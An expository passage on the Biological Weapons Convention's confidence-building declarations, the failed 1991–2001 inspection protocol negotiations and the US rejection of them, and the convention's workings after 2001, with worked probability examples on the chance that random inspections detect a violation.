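Experts from 39 parties met in Geneva the following spring to design the forms. They set 15 April as the deadline for a report on the previous calendar year, and that deadline still applies. In 1991 the third review conference added questions about defence programmes, past weapons programmes, national laws and vaccine factories. In 2011 the seventh review conference dropped form D, on contacts between scientists, and made small changes to the others. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) gives this chronology.

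| Form | What the state reports | Since |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Laboratories that meet very high safety standards or specialise in permitted work directly related to the convention: name, location, general description of activities | 1986 |
| A, part 2 | National research and development programmes for biological defence | 1991 |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern: disease, approximate area, number of cases | 1986 |
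| C | How it encourages scientists to publish research related to the convention | 1986 |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | 1991 |
| F | Past offensive and defensive research and development programmes | 1991 |
| G | Factories that produce vaccines for people | 1991 |

A cover sheet lets a government tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each form. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit* advises that a late return is much better than none.

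If the forms had existed in 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, Form B would have called for the disease, the rough area and the number of cases. Soviet officials could have completed it using their story of infected meat. Form A might have listed Compound 19 with a general description of its work, and officials there were ready to say they were developing a better vaccine, which was lawful. A foreign reader would have usefully learned that anthrax had struck a city with a military microbiology site. But no form calls for the kind of evidence that Meselson's team needed to trace the outbreak to the site.

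Governments send their returns to the convention's support unit, which posts them on a website. Every party can read all of them, but the public can read only those whose governments consent, which were between 35 and 40 per cent of the total in 2017–21. Until 2006 the United Nations printed the returns in one volume, exactly as submitted, and delivered it to the parties' diplomatic missions. The volume typically had more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages. The website is easier to use, but the convention still has no budget for translation.

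### Who files

Seventeen governments filed declarations in 1987. The number reached 52 in 1996, fell to 35 by 2003 and has mostly risen since. More than half of the parties took part for the first time in 2021, when 92 of 183 filed. There were 106 declarations in 2023 and 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 9 December 2025, 117 of the 189 parties (62 per cent) had filed for that year. CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025) describes it as the sixth record year in a row.

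The decline after 1996 came while the parties were negotiating a protocol that would have made declarations compulsory. Some governments may have seen little point in filing declarations under a temporary system, but this is a guess, since the support unit has received little information about why states don't file.

The recent rise is easier to explain, because the convention's support unit has been running training events. Daniel Feakes, who heads the unit, described them in August 2025 to the Working Group, which the parties had set up in 2022 to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. He said the unit had held 55 events since 2022 for people from 145 parties, and that the number of parties that had never filed had dropped from 62 in 2020 to 35 (United Nations, transcript of *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). Donors paid for most of this work, and Feakes warned that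 the progress could reverse if they stopped.

This suggests that many absent governments lacked staff and know-how more than willingness. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025) reports that Bhutan's delegation made the same argument that month. A first return is hard to prepare because an official has to find out which ministries, universities and companies do relevant research, often without legal power to demand an answer. But a shortage of staff is a less convincing excuse for some other governments. By 2021 North Korea had filed once, in 1990, and Iran had filed in eleven of thirty-five years.

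The parties also disagree about whether they have to file. The measures are not in the treaty. The 1986 conference declared that parties "are to implement" them, but "on the basis of mutual co-operation", which suggests that filing is voluntary. Those who see an obligation argue that the parties adopted the measures by consensus at a review conference, just as they adopt decisions on financial contributions and future meetings, which everybody treats as commitments. Those who see filing as voluntary reply that a commitment without legal force leaves each government to decide how far to take part. Later review conferences did not strengthen the case for an obligation, since they only "urged" or "called upon" parties to file.

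In the August 2025 debate, delegates mostly repeated these positions, and several proposed ending the argument by making returns mandatory. That would settle the legal question but would not make the returns more accurate. Some supporters of a legal duty want it only as part of a wider agreement that includes verification.

### Who reads the returns

The support unit may count the returns but has no mandate to analyse their contents. That leaves the analysis to each government, and few seem to do much of it. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit polled the national officials who prepare the returns. Of about sixty who answered, 29 per cent never looked at other countries' returns, 30 per cent hardly ever did, 34 per cent sometimes did, and 7 per cent, about four people, read them regularly.

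The poll probably undercounts the readers who matter. The officials who fill in the forms often work in health or science ministries, and a government that suspected its neighbour would presumably have someone else read the neighbour's declaration. Even so, the result is awkward for a scheme that works only if governments learn about one another.

The fullest evaluation is *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University (2024). They held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024. Thirty-eight of those people worked on or with national delegations, and fifteen were independent experts. The researchers coded the interviews by theme and counted how often each theme came up. They recorded what people thought of the returns but did not check whether any return was accurate. Their sample also leaned towards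 states that file regularly, which accounted for 17 of the 23 interviews with delegations, and the published list of participants names nobody from the Russian, Chinese or Iranian governments.

Even so, Shearer and colleagues write that the measures "have not made a meaningful impact" on confidence in compliance. Many of those interviewed worried about missing or false information. Some expected that a government would never report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find elsewhere. Interviewees most feared deliberate deception by particular states, but they also described many innocent errors. Governments disagree about what counts as biological defence, key terms change meaning in translation, and an overworked official may not know about every relevant laboratory. There is no agreed procedure for asking about a return that looks odd. A few delegations said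 they had raised questions privately with the government concerned, but this does not help other parties with the same doubts.

Some interviewees thought that the forms now collect the wrong information. Form A concentrates on the laboratories with the strictest containment, although scientists can do much sensitive work in ordinary ones, and a modern project may need far less space and staff than one in the 1980s. A list of vaccine factories reveals less about a country's priorities when companies supply the whole world. People can now find outbreak news and scientific papers online long before the forms are due the following April. But interviewees expected that countries would submit fewer forms if longer ones meant more work.

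Governments that do read returns tend to choose a few from neighbours, countries with similar research, or states they suspect. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it favours governments with analysts and translators. One person interviewed recalled an estimate that translating all the returns by hand would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. The website has offered machine translation since 2024, but only for public returns, because the software belongs to an outside company. Returns that governments keep from the public are therefore harder for other governments to read.

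### Returns from governments with something to hide

The support unit's records show that nine states sent a return every year from 1987 to 2021. Eight were Western: the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Spain. The ninth was the Soviet Union, later Russia.

In each of the first five years, the Soviet government submitted a declaration while running the largest known biological weapons programme in breach of the treaty. The records do not include what it wrote. But Gorbachev was still denying the programme to Western leaders in 1991, and it's hard to believe his officials were disclosing it on a form that went to every party.

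Iraq, which ratified in 1991, filed its first return in 1993, while it was still denying its weapons programme to UN inspectors. South Africa also filed its first return that year, four years before the public learned of Project Coast. All three governments described earlier as having secret programmes filed at least one return before those programmes were publicly known or fully admitted. Filing was little burden to them. Regular returns are not evidence of compliance, and the long campaign to increase their number cannot change that.

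Few officials now claim that the measures can replace verification. Feakes told the Working Group that they were not designed to assess compliance and are no substitute for verification. He added that they are not "declarations" either, because in arms control that word usually means a formal statement that inspectors can check. Russia and Iran both said in the same debate that the measures could not replace a legally binding verification mechanism. Switzerland agreed that they could not replace verification, but argued that they would matter for years to come, since nobody knew when or whether verification would arrive.

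Defenders of the measures make more modest claims, some of which have evidence behind them. Delegations told Shearer and colleagues that gathering the information had taught them what research their own country was doing, put them in touch with the people responsible for it, and exposed gaps in their laws. Poorer countries used returns to find partners for scientific aid. These benefits matter because a government can hardly meet its duties under Article IV if it doesn't know where the laboratories are. But they improve a government's knowledge of its own country, and other governments gain confidence only if they read the returns and believe them.

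The habit of filing also seems to last. Shearer and colleagues found that 88 of 128 states that had first filed by 2020 filed in at least half of the years that followed. Without the states that joined in the first five years, the proportion was still 60 per cent. Personal contacts are probably less durable, since 42 per cent of the officials in the 2024 poll had been preparing returns for only one or two years.

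The most interesting defence of the declarations is that a false return creates a record that can later be used to show that the government lied. Something like this happened in Iraq, where the mismatch between declarations and imports helped to force the first confession. Without a declaration, the UN inspectors would have had purchase records but no official statement to check them against. A state with good national intelligence could use the yearly returns in the same way, by checking whether a suspicious site appears on form A. Some governments already study how others describe their past offensive programmes on form F, and Russia's account deserves such attention because its officials have gone back on Yeltsin's admission.

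The comparison with Iraq, however, makes the yearly returns look better than they are. Iraq's declarations were compulsory and detailed, and inspectors could demand an explanation for every discrepancy. The yearly forms ask for general descriptions, and a government caught leaving out a laboratory can say that it read the definition differently. Given how much honest confusion Shearer and colleagues found, that excuse would often be plausible. The omission would also be discovered only after someone had obtained better evidence elsewhere. In the Soviet case that evidence was Pasechnik's testimony, and the incomplete return added little to it.

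The returns are more useful when the state filing them is not trying to deceive anyone. A new high-security laboratory might alarm a neighbouring state that had not been told about it, and a return that gives its location and purpose in advance could prevent a false accusation. The parties agreed on roughly this purpose in 1986. Nobody knows how often the returns achieve it, because there is no record of suspicions that never arose.

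### Visits by invitation

Some parties have proposed supplementing the written declarations with peer review, in which a state invites experts from other countries to examine how it carries out the convention, sometimes with a tour of its laboratories. Visitors can ask follow-up questions that the forms don't allow, and a host that is complying can resolve doubts quickly.

Because such visits are voluntary, the host decides whether to hold one, whom to invite and what to show. The 1991 visits to Soviet institutes raised suspicions even though the hosts controlled the tour, but Moscow had agreed to them only under heavy pressure. A government with a secret programme would have no reason to invite anyone, and other parties could infer little from its silence, since invitations are not required.

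Some parties support these exercises as a way to try out methods that a future verification system might use, while others see them as a distraction from negotiating one. In August 2026 the Working Group provisionally agreed on a paragraph that balances voluntary steps of this kind against proposals to change the forms. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), that agreement binds nobody unless the group adopts its whole report.

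## The inspection protocol and its collapse, 1991–2001

At the third review conference, in 1991, some governments wanted more than declarations that nobody checked, and proposed negotiating a legally binding addition to the convention, which diplomats came to call the protocol. The United States blocked this, arguing that no international body could verify compliance with a ban on biological weapons, and agreed only to a technical study by government experts. In 2001 it ended the negotiation that grew out of that study. People who took part still disagree about whether the negotiation would otherwise have succeeded and whether the inspections would have been worthwhile.

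### From a study to a negotiation

The experts met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some, such as declarations, need no travel, while others, such as visits and inspections, bring foreigners into a laboratory. Ward (2004), in *The BWC Protocol*, calls the results "vague and inconclusive", while Rosenberg (2001), in *US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, calls the report positive. Ward was deputy head of the American delegation from 1995 to February 2001, and Rosenberg chaired a working group of the Federation of American Scientists that supported the protocol, so neither was a neutral observer. Both descriptions can be true, because a measure can be useful without settling whether a state complies.

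American policy changed under President Clinton. His administration shared the earlier doubts about verification but thought greater openness about biological work could still deter violations. In September 1994 a special conference of the parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to draft a binding protocol that might include verification measures. Donald Mahley, the American official who would reject the resulting protocol seven years later, told the conference that every measure in it should be compulsory and that negotiators should consider visits to facilities. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) quotes his remarks at length.

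The group's mandate combined aims that did not fit together well. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance. Russia would agree to talks only if they also covered definitions of the convention's terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, which speaks for many developing countries, insisted on measures to carry out Article X, the promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. The group worked by consensus, so any of the roughly 55 participating states could hold up one subject until it got its way on another.

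Western governments also disagreed among themselves. The European Union wanted to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention, with broad declarations, random inspections to check them and a large organisation. One faction in the US government agreed. Another thought biology was too different from chemistry, and wanted few declarations, a small organisation and strong powers to investigate particular suspicions. Ward describes a struggle between the two factions from 1995 to 2000 that left the United States unable to lead. Rosenberg blames agencies protecting their own turf. Britain, rather than the United States, did much of the drafting on compliance.

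From 1997 the group worked on a "rolling text", in which square brackets marked every disputed passage. By 2001 the text ran to well over 300 pages and had about 1,400 brackets. On 30 March the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, proposed his own 210-page compromise without brackets. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reports that Tóth meant it to make "all delegations unhappy", as a sign that everyone had given something up.

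### What states would have had to declare

Tóth's text would have created an international organisation with a technical staff, a director-general, and an Executive Council of member states drawn from each region. Each party would first have had to give a general account of any offensive programme it had between 1946 and the date the convention took effect for it, with more detail about weapons sites in the last ten years of that period. China had wanted the account to start in 1925 so that it would cover Japan's wartime programme. No one seems to have got the end date changed. On the wording Rissanen describes, Russia would not have had to account for the Soviet programme after March 1975, the period when it was largest.

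Parties would also have declared each year their current work on defence against biological weapons. They would have had to summarise the whole programme but name only certain sites, chiefly those where more than 15 people studied subjects such as how agents cause disease or behave in the air. A state with fewer than ten such sites could have declared only the largest ones, as long as they accounted for 80 per cent of the effort. If a programme was too small to meet these tests, the threshold would have dropped to two people. The United States had pressed for limits of this kind.

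The draft text demanded less of commercial industry. Rosenberg points out that it required no significant information about pharmaceutical plants, apart from those that made licensed vaccines, and exempted them from visits. In trials and surveys, Canada expected to declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40, and the five Nordic countries 50 in total. Pearson and colleagues take these figures as proof that the negotiators had picked out the sites that mattered most. The figures also show that the declarations would have left out a great deal of lawful biology.

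### Visits and investigations

Under Tóth's text, the organisation's inspectors would have visited some declared sites, chosen at random, to build confidence that the declarations were consistent. The host would have had at least two weeks' notice of these "transparency visits" and would have decided what the inspectors saw. Inspectors could not have taken samples, and if the host had refused them access to a room, their report could not have commented on the refusal. If locked doors had made them suspicious, as they had the visitors to Soviet institutes in 1991, the inspectors could not have told other governments why.

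A second kind of visit would have dealt with doubts about a particular declaration. The procedure had several stages:

1. A party that found an error or omission asked for an explanation, and the other state had 30 days to reply in writing.
2. If the reply did not satisfy, the two sides met. The state under question could invite inspectors at any time.
3. If it did not, the director-general could suggest that it might.
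4. If no invitation came within 21 days, the matter went to the Executive Council, which could order a visit. It was to decide by consensus where possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority.

A state that wanted to stall could spend more than seven weeks on the written reply and the wait for an invitation before the Council took up the case. If the complaint was that a state had left a site off its declaration, that state could choose a looser consultation procedure instead. European governments considered compulsory clarification visits the most important activity in the protocol, while China and Iran thought them unnecessary.

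Accusations of an actual breach would have led to an investigation. If a state alleged a biological attack on its own territory, investigators would have gone unless three-quarters of the Council voted to stop them. Investigating a suspect laboratory or factory, declared or not, would have required a simple majority in favour. Investigators looking into an outbreak of human disease could have worked in an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, or 2,000 if the host agreed. The human cases at Sverdlovsk would have fitted easily inside such an area.

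No single state could have blocked any of this by its vote. Moscow could veto an inquiry into its own laboratories under Article VI of the convention, but under Tóth's text it would have needed half the Council on its side to block one. A large country might have won that support but could not have counted on it. Moscow could still have hindered investigators once they arrived.

### Protection for secrets and trade

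The text allowed states to protect commercial and military information during visits. Declarations did not have to contain trade secrets, and one article stated that nothing in the protocol should impede work on defences. Rosenberg judges these safeguards stronger than those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States had already accepted that convention, which covers some of the same sites because toxins fall under both treaties.

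Export controls caused more trouble. Most Western governments coordinate their controls on sensitive equipment through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that China, Iran and others regarded as a way of keeping poorer countries out of biotechnology. Tóth's draft would have required every party to regulate its exports, obtain assurances about how buyers would use certain equipment, and report totals for some types of exports, but it left the Australia Group in place. China wanted any controls outside the protocol abolished or amended to fit it, while the European Union objected even to a clause inviting states to consult one another about exports. At the end of the May session, Tóth said that positions were still "very far apart".

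The protocol would have taken effect once 65 states had ratified it, provided that about half of them came in set numbers from six regions. No single government could have blocked it, whereas any of 44 named countries could block the treaty banning nuclear tests by not ratifying it. Iran wanted a similar rule for the protocol, requiring ratification by 50 listed countries with advanced biotechnology. It said it no longer trusted promises that states outside such treaties would come under pressure to join.

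### The American rejection

The last scheduled session opened on 23 July 2001. *A Turning Point to Nowhere?* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that by the third day about fifty states, nearly all of those taking part, had accepted Tóth's text as the basis for finishing the negotiation. Mahley then spoke for the new George W. Bush administration, rejecting the text and saying that no change to it would help (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, State Department, 2001).

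Mahley's main argument was that there were too many relevant biological sites to list and inspect. Chemical weapons need ingredients that only a limited number of recognisable plants can make, so a treaty can list those plants and have them inspected regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands. A declaration would therefore cover an almost arbitrary selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, which Mahley called "twice-removed randomness". Most visits would also be in countries with large, open biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to be hiding anything.

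He added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even these would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. On this view, no inspections would work, and strong ones would also expose legitimate secrets. He cited extensive analysis but gave none of its results.

Pearson and colleagues answer that the negotiators had never tried to list every relevant site, only the most relevant ones. The chemical treaty doesn't list every capable plant either, since it exempts those that handle small quantities and those that could make a listed chemical but don't. Pearson and colleagues also object that no treaty's inspections give complete information, and that Mahley should have compared the protocol with the convention as it stood. That comparison is fair and favours the protocol, but it doesn't show that the gain was large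 enough to matter, which was Mahley's point.

Mahley was more favourable to the protocol's short-notice investigations of suspect sites. When a reporter asked about them at a press conference the same day (State Department, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001), he said they were not among the great difficulties he had described in his speech and could have "some value" if aimed at places under particular suspicion. He did not think they would work within this protocol, but he did not explain why.

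He also maintained that the American objections were old. American diplomats had certainly resisted particular measures for years, but the conclusion that no protocol along these lines could be worth having appears to have been new. Pearson and colleagues found that the United States had submitted 16 of the more than 450 working papers from governments, and that none of the 16 suggested opposition to the whole approach. Working papers are a crude measure of what a government thinks, but in July 1998 the United States had also joined 28 other states in calling for declarations, visits, investigations and a small permanent organisation. Rosenberg adds that American demands caused many of the text's weaknesses, including the limits on declaring defence sites and the host's control over visits.

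Bush's officials disputed even that. A policy review had found 37 problems with the text, and Secretary of State Colin Powell said that the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same decision. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied in a newspaper article that the administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Whitehair and Brugger report both claims in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. Neither can be tested, because Clinton left office two months before Tóth produced his text.

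### Drug companies and secret defence work

American drug companies had distrusted inspections since the Russian visit to Pfizer in the 1990s. According to Rosenberg, they worried most that a competitor could copy their microbial strains from a sample, so the text ruled out sampling on routine visits. Mahley argued that other secrets would still leak. An inspector who saw a plant's capacity could work out the size of its market, and the arrangement of ordinary equipment might reveal how a company kept its costs down. A company that used its right to refuse access might look guilty, and could clear itself only by giving up the secret. Mahley denied that lobbying by the industry had decided the matter.

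Pearson replied in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), in the September issue of a bulletin from the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group that Matthew Meselson helped to run. He calculates that the United States would have received at most seven random visits a year, a tiny fraction of the inspections that health and safety regulators already carried out. He also corrects Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, who had claimed that the protocol would let Libyan and Iraqi inspectors into American drug companies. The inspectors would have worked for the organisation, and a host could have refused any nationality it distrusted.

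The commercial risk looks small, because the host controlled access and most drug factories were exempt. But the same rules limited what inspectors could learn about a factory that was breaking the treaty, so each added protection for industry strengthened Mahley's other complaint, that the visits would find nothing.

Biological defence mattered more. The United States had described a larger programme than any other country in the talks, and Mahley said that declarations covering all such work would put sensitive security information at intolerable risk. On 4 September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the programme included secret projects. According to Pearson's summary of the report, these involved recreating a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had already described openly, building a small germ factory from commercially available equipment, and building and testing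 a Soviet-designed bomb. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

A government may reasonably want to know what an enemy could build. However, Article I allows biological agents for protective purposes but makes no such allowance for weapons designed to deliver them, so the bomb was much harder to justify than a vaccine. Whether it broke the treaty depends on why the officials built it, and other governments had only their word for that. An editorial in the same issue of the bulletin argues that routinely declaring the location and general nature of lawful defence work reassures other governments, whereas learning the same facts from a leak alarms them. The protocol might not have revealed these projects, however, because it asked for summaries, exempted small sites in large programmes and, as Pearson himself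 stresses, did not require a state to reveal national security information.

### The end of the negotiation

The other countries were unwilling to finish the protocol without the United States. Diplomats told one another that an agreement would mean little without the country with the largest biotechnology industry, and that China and Russia would probably stay out too, so inspections would cover only the protocol's supporters. Pearson and colleagues urged the others to go ahead and persuade the Americans later, but on 3 August Tóth reported that most delegations thought this was no longer possible.

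The group then tried to write a report. It agreed on nearly everything, including a statement that its mandate remained in force, but not on how to describe the session. Cuba and Iran wanted the text to name the United States, or at least to mention "one delegation", and Western governments refused. In the early hours of 18 August Tóth closed the session without a report.

The fifth review conference opened on 19 November, a few weeks after the anthrax letters in the United States. John Bolton, who led the American delegation, accused Iraq, North Korea, Iran, Libya, Syria and Sudan of pursuing biological weapons, and argued that the protocol would have given violators a "safe harbor". Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, ask why the United States had not used the convention's existing procedures, as Cuba did in 1997 when it called a formal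 meeting under Article V to air an accusation against the Americans. They think a violator would probably have stayed out of the protocol rather than use it as cover. If so, the protocol would not have sheltered violators, but its inspectors would never have reached the states that worried people most.

On 7 December, the last day of the conference, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead. No other country supported this. The Americans had not mentioned the plan even at a meeting of Western countries earlier that day, and one European official called their failure to raise it sooner "treacherous" and "sabotage". Bolton replied that the last day is when people negotiate. A State Department official said that the conference had already been heading for failure, because Iran and others would not accept language about violations,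 and that the Europeans were using the proposal as an excuse. Brugger gives both accounts in *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. The delegates had by then largely agreed on several practical steps, including national criminal laws against biological weapons and help with outbreaks, but they suspended the conference for a year without adopting any of them.

### Whether the talks would have failed anyway

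Ward argues that the American announcement only hastened a collapse that was already coming. He thinks some participants wanted to weaken the convention, and his best evidence concerns Russia. Russia proposed limits on the quantity of each agent that a laboratory could hold without suspicion, which would have replaced the convention's test of purpose with a numerical one and protected anyone who stayed below the limit. It first wanted only the Security Council to be able to authorise investigations. Later it proposed a long expert review that would have excluded evidence from defectors, which had exposed the Soviet programme. Ward infers that Russia was protecting illegal work. That is plausible, given that its military laboratories were closed to outsiders, but a government might also resist scrutiny because it was embarrassed about the past.

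He makes a similar case about developing countries. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement proposed that visits to give technical help take priority over random visits, which meant that enough requests for help could have reduced random visits to zero. Iran, India, Pakistan and China led an effort to let a panel of experts overrule a government that refused an export. To defend a refusal, the exporting government would have had to show that the buyer was violating the convention, which would often have meant revealing its own intelligence sources.

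Tóth left out most of these demands. Ward accepts this and argues that the text could not win consensus without them, because the governments behind them would have blocked it until the West gave way. Ward adds that a protocol with those concessions would have harmed the convention. Ward treats it as decisive that China, Cuba, Iran, Indonesia, Libya, Pakistan and Sri Lanka had jointly called for a return to the rolling text on 4 May 2001.

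Rissanen's reports complicate his account. Within days of the joint statement, some of these governments were commenting on Tóth's text, and by late July Iran and Cuba had said they were ready to work on it. India, which had not signed the statement, thought the remaining problems could be solved within the text's framework. These governments risked little by saying so, because everyone expected the United States to reject the text, and some diplomats suspected that their colleagues were trying to look cooperative before it did. Accepting a text as a basis for talks also left the disputes about exports and investigations unresolved.

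Agreement by November 2001 therefore looks unlikely, but Ward doesn't show that it was impossible. He notes that the treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear testing both emerged from a chairman's compromise after difficult final bargaining, although he believes discontent was much greater this time. Because of the American decision, nobody found out how much China, Iran and Russia would have conceded.

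### How likely random visits were to find anything

The protocol's supporters meant it to deter violations and did not claim that its inspectors would reliably catch violators. Rosenberg writes that high confidence of detection is not possible and was never the aim. The bulletin's editorial describes declarations, visits and investigations as a system for making a government less sure it could keep banned work hidden.

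Two invented examples illustrate how much uncertainty random visits might create. In the first, a country declares 100 sites, one of which secretly does weapons work. Inspectors visit four sites a year, chosen at random, and have a 30 per cent chance of recognising the weapons work if they visit the right site. Each year they have a 4 per cent chance of visiting that site, and so a 1.2 per cent chance (0.04 × 0.3) of detecting the work. The chance that they miss it ten years in a row is 0.988¹⁰, or about 0.89, so the programme runs about an 11 per cent risk of exposure in a decade.

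The table varies the assumptions. Seven visits a year is Pearson's maximum for the United States.

| Invented case, 100 declared sites | Chance of detection in a year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Four visits, 30% recognition | 1.2% | 11% |
| Seven visits, 30% recognition | 2.1% | 19% |
| Four visits, certain recognition | 4% | 34% |
| Seven visits, certain recognition | 7% | 52% |
| Illicit site not declared | 0% | 0% |

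At four visits a year, even perfect inspectors would probably miss the site for ten years. If the government does not declare the site, inspectors would never find it through random visits.

The second invented example concerns false alarms. Inspectors visit 1,000 sites, of which 10 (1 per cent) are illicit. They recognise 80 per cent of the illicit sites, which gives 8 correct alarms. They also raise false alarms at 10 per cent of the 990 lawful sites, which gives 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 alarms, or about 7 per cent, are correct. This gives some support to Mahley's worry about innocent companies. Because so few sites are illicit, inspectors who seem fairly accurate would still be wrong about most of the sites they found suspicious.

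Both examples treat the violator as passive, and so leave out deterrence. Rosenberg draws on an argument by Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, about how a government would respond to visits. Without visits, the best place to hide a weapons programme is a legitimate laboratory, where the staff and equipment look normal. The prospect of visits would lead a cautious government to move the work to a secret site, where it would have no innocent explanation for its equipment and discovery alone would reveal a breach. On this argument, visits deter violations even if inspectors never find anything, because they make hiding more difficult and expensive.

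This is the strongest argument for random visits, but it only partly applies to Tóth's text. It assumes inspectors can visit the places that would make good cover, and the text exempted most pharmaceutical plants, so a government could have used one of those. Deterrence also depends on how much risk a government will accept. The Soviet leadership continued its programme after Sverdlovsk had brought public accusations, so an extra risk of one or two per cent a year would hardly have stopped it. A smaller country with more to fear from exposure might have been more cautious.

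The examples also leave out investigations that start from intelligence. Suppose a defector or an intercepted message has already established a 50 per cent chance that a particular site is illicit. With the same inspectors as in the second example, an alarm would then be right about 89 per cent of the time. This is why a request to investigate a named site is far more useful than a random visit, and why Russia's proposal to exclude defectors' evidence would have done so much damage. Trade figures could also have supplied leads, as they did in Iraq, although states would have reported only totals under the protocol.

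Pearson and colleagues rate the deterrent effect of investigations as high, above that of random visits, which they rate as good. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. Mahley also saw some value in investigating suspect sites, so the two sides were closer on this than on anything else. The proposals Bush published on 1 November 2001 did not build on this. They included a United Nations procedure for suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks, but for a suspect laboratory where nobody had yet fallen ill, they offered only unspecified "procedures for addressing BWC compliance concerns".

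## Carrying on without inspections, 2001 to December 2026

Delegates resumed the suspended review conference in November 2002, left the protocol aside and agreed to meet once a year instead. This was roughly what the United States had asked for in 2001. Each meeting had a set subject, such as national laws against biological weapons, the security of pathogen collections or codes of conduct for scientists, but none covered verification. Experts met first to compare what their countries were doing, diplomats discussed it some months later, and anything that needed a decision had to wait for the next review conference.

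### Yearly meetings and a staff of four

Later review conferences renewed this arrangement with new subjects, but the parties have never settled whether a yearly meeting may decide anything. Some governments insist that only a review conference can. Others reply that a review conference may delegate its powers to another meeting, and they have a precedent from 2016, when the eighth review conference could not agree on a work programme and left the job to the 2017 meeting, which adopted one for 2018–20 (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). Richard Guthrie, who observes the meetings, reports that someone eventually asked why the same states, often sitting in the same room, could be trusted to decide correctly only once every five years (CBW Events, *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2025).

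The parties have held no substantive discussion at their yearly meetings since 2022, because Russia objects to the terms on which observers take part. They cannot adopt rules of procedure without Russia's consent, so for three years running they have done little more than arrange the following year's meetings. In December 2025 the chair suspended the meeting to look for a way around the objection. When the delegates returned ninety minutes later, they were told they would deal only with procedure, and the meeting closed the same day. Governments submitted their planned speeches in writing. About a dozen delegations spoke at the meeting, and none explicitly supported Russia.

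The sixth review conference created the convention's support unit in 2006 with three posts, and the ninth added a fourth in 2022. The unit organises meetings, collects the yearly declarations and helps governments that want to join or to write national laws. In August 2025 it estimated that a proposed new group on verification would cost about $600,000 a year. CBW Events puts that at roughly 30 per cent of the convention's annual budget, which implies a total of about $2 million.

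Membership still grew, from about 143 parties in 2001 to 189 after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. No party has withdrawn. Of the eight states still outside, Israel has never signed, and Egypt signed in 1972 but has not ratified. The lack of inspections evidently hasn't deterred governments from joining, and it may have helped, since a small country can become a party without setting up an office to receive inspectors. But because members don't have to accept inspections, joining is weaker evidence of a government's intentions than joining the chemical treaty.

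### National laws and the Secretary-General's investigators

Article IV requires each party to outlaw biological weapons on its own territory, but for decades many parties passed no such law and faced no consequences. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the exposure of a Pakistani scientist's private trade in nuclear technology. The resolution obliges every UN member to pass and enforce laws that stop terrorists and other private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. It is legally binding, unlike the yearly declarations, and it covers states that never joined the convention.

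A committee of the Council collects national reports on these laws and helps match governments that need advice with governments that offer it, but it has no inspectors. Its work hinders terrorist groups and crooked suppliers, and CBW Events points out that companies have supplied secret weapons programmes abroad without their own governments knowing. A state that licenses its laboratories also knows what to put in its declaration. But Resolution 1540 leaves enforcement to governments, so it does nothing about a government that is itself building the weapons.

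The UN Secretary-General can investigate one kind of breach, the use of biological weapons. Britain wanted the treaty to give him this role in 1969, but the final text left it out. In 1987 the General Assembly gave him a version of it outside the convention. Any UN member may report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and he may send a team without first asking the Security Council. The UN has no standing inspectors for this purpose, so he relies on a list of experts and laboratories that governments put forward.

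The best-known mission went to Syria in 2013 and confirmed that the nerve agent sarin had been used against civilians near Damascus. The team could enter only because the Syrian government agreed, and it had no authority to say who was responsible. Nobody has yet used the mechanism to investigate a biological attack, which would be harder because investigators would first have to show that the outbreak was deliberate. The mechanism also covers only the use of weapons, which excludes an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk or a weapons factory that has not yet harmed anyone.

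Some parties think the mechanism is too valuable to put at risk. In the August 2025 talks, several delegations accepted that any future verification system should be able to investigate alleged attacks, but wanted the Secretary-General's powers left alone until such a system was in force.

### Cuba's complaint, 1997

Accusations that do not involve an attack have to go through the convention's own procedures. The parties agreed in 1986 that any of them could call a formal consultative meeting under Article V, and Cuba was the first to do so, in 1997. Cuba said that an American aircraft crossing the island in October 1996 had released a substance, and that a crop-eating insect had appeared in potato fields in the area some weeks later. The United States replied that the aircraft, a crop-sprayer on its way to Colombia, had released smoke to show its position to a Cuban airliner, and that the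 insect was already spreading through the Caribbean.

The parties met in Geneva for three days that August under a British chairman and then invited governments to send written assessments. About a dozen did. In December the chairman reported that the parties could not reach a definite conclusion, because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

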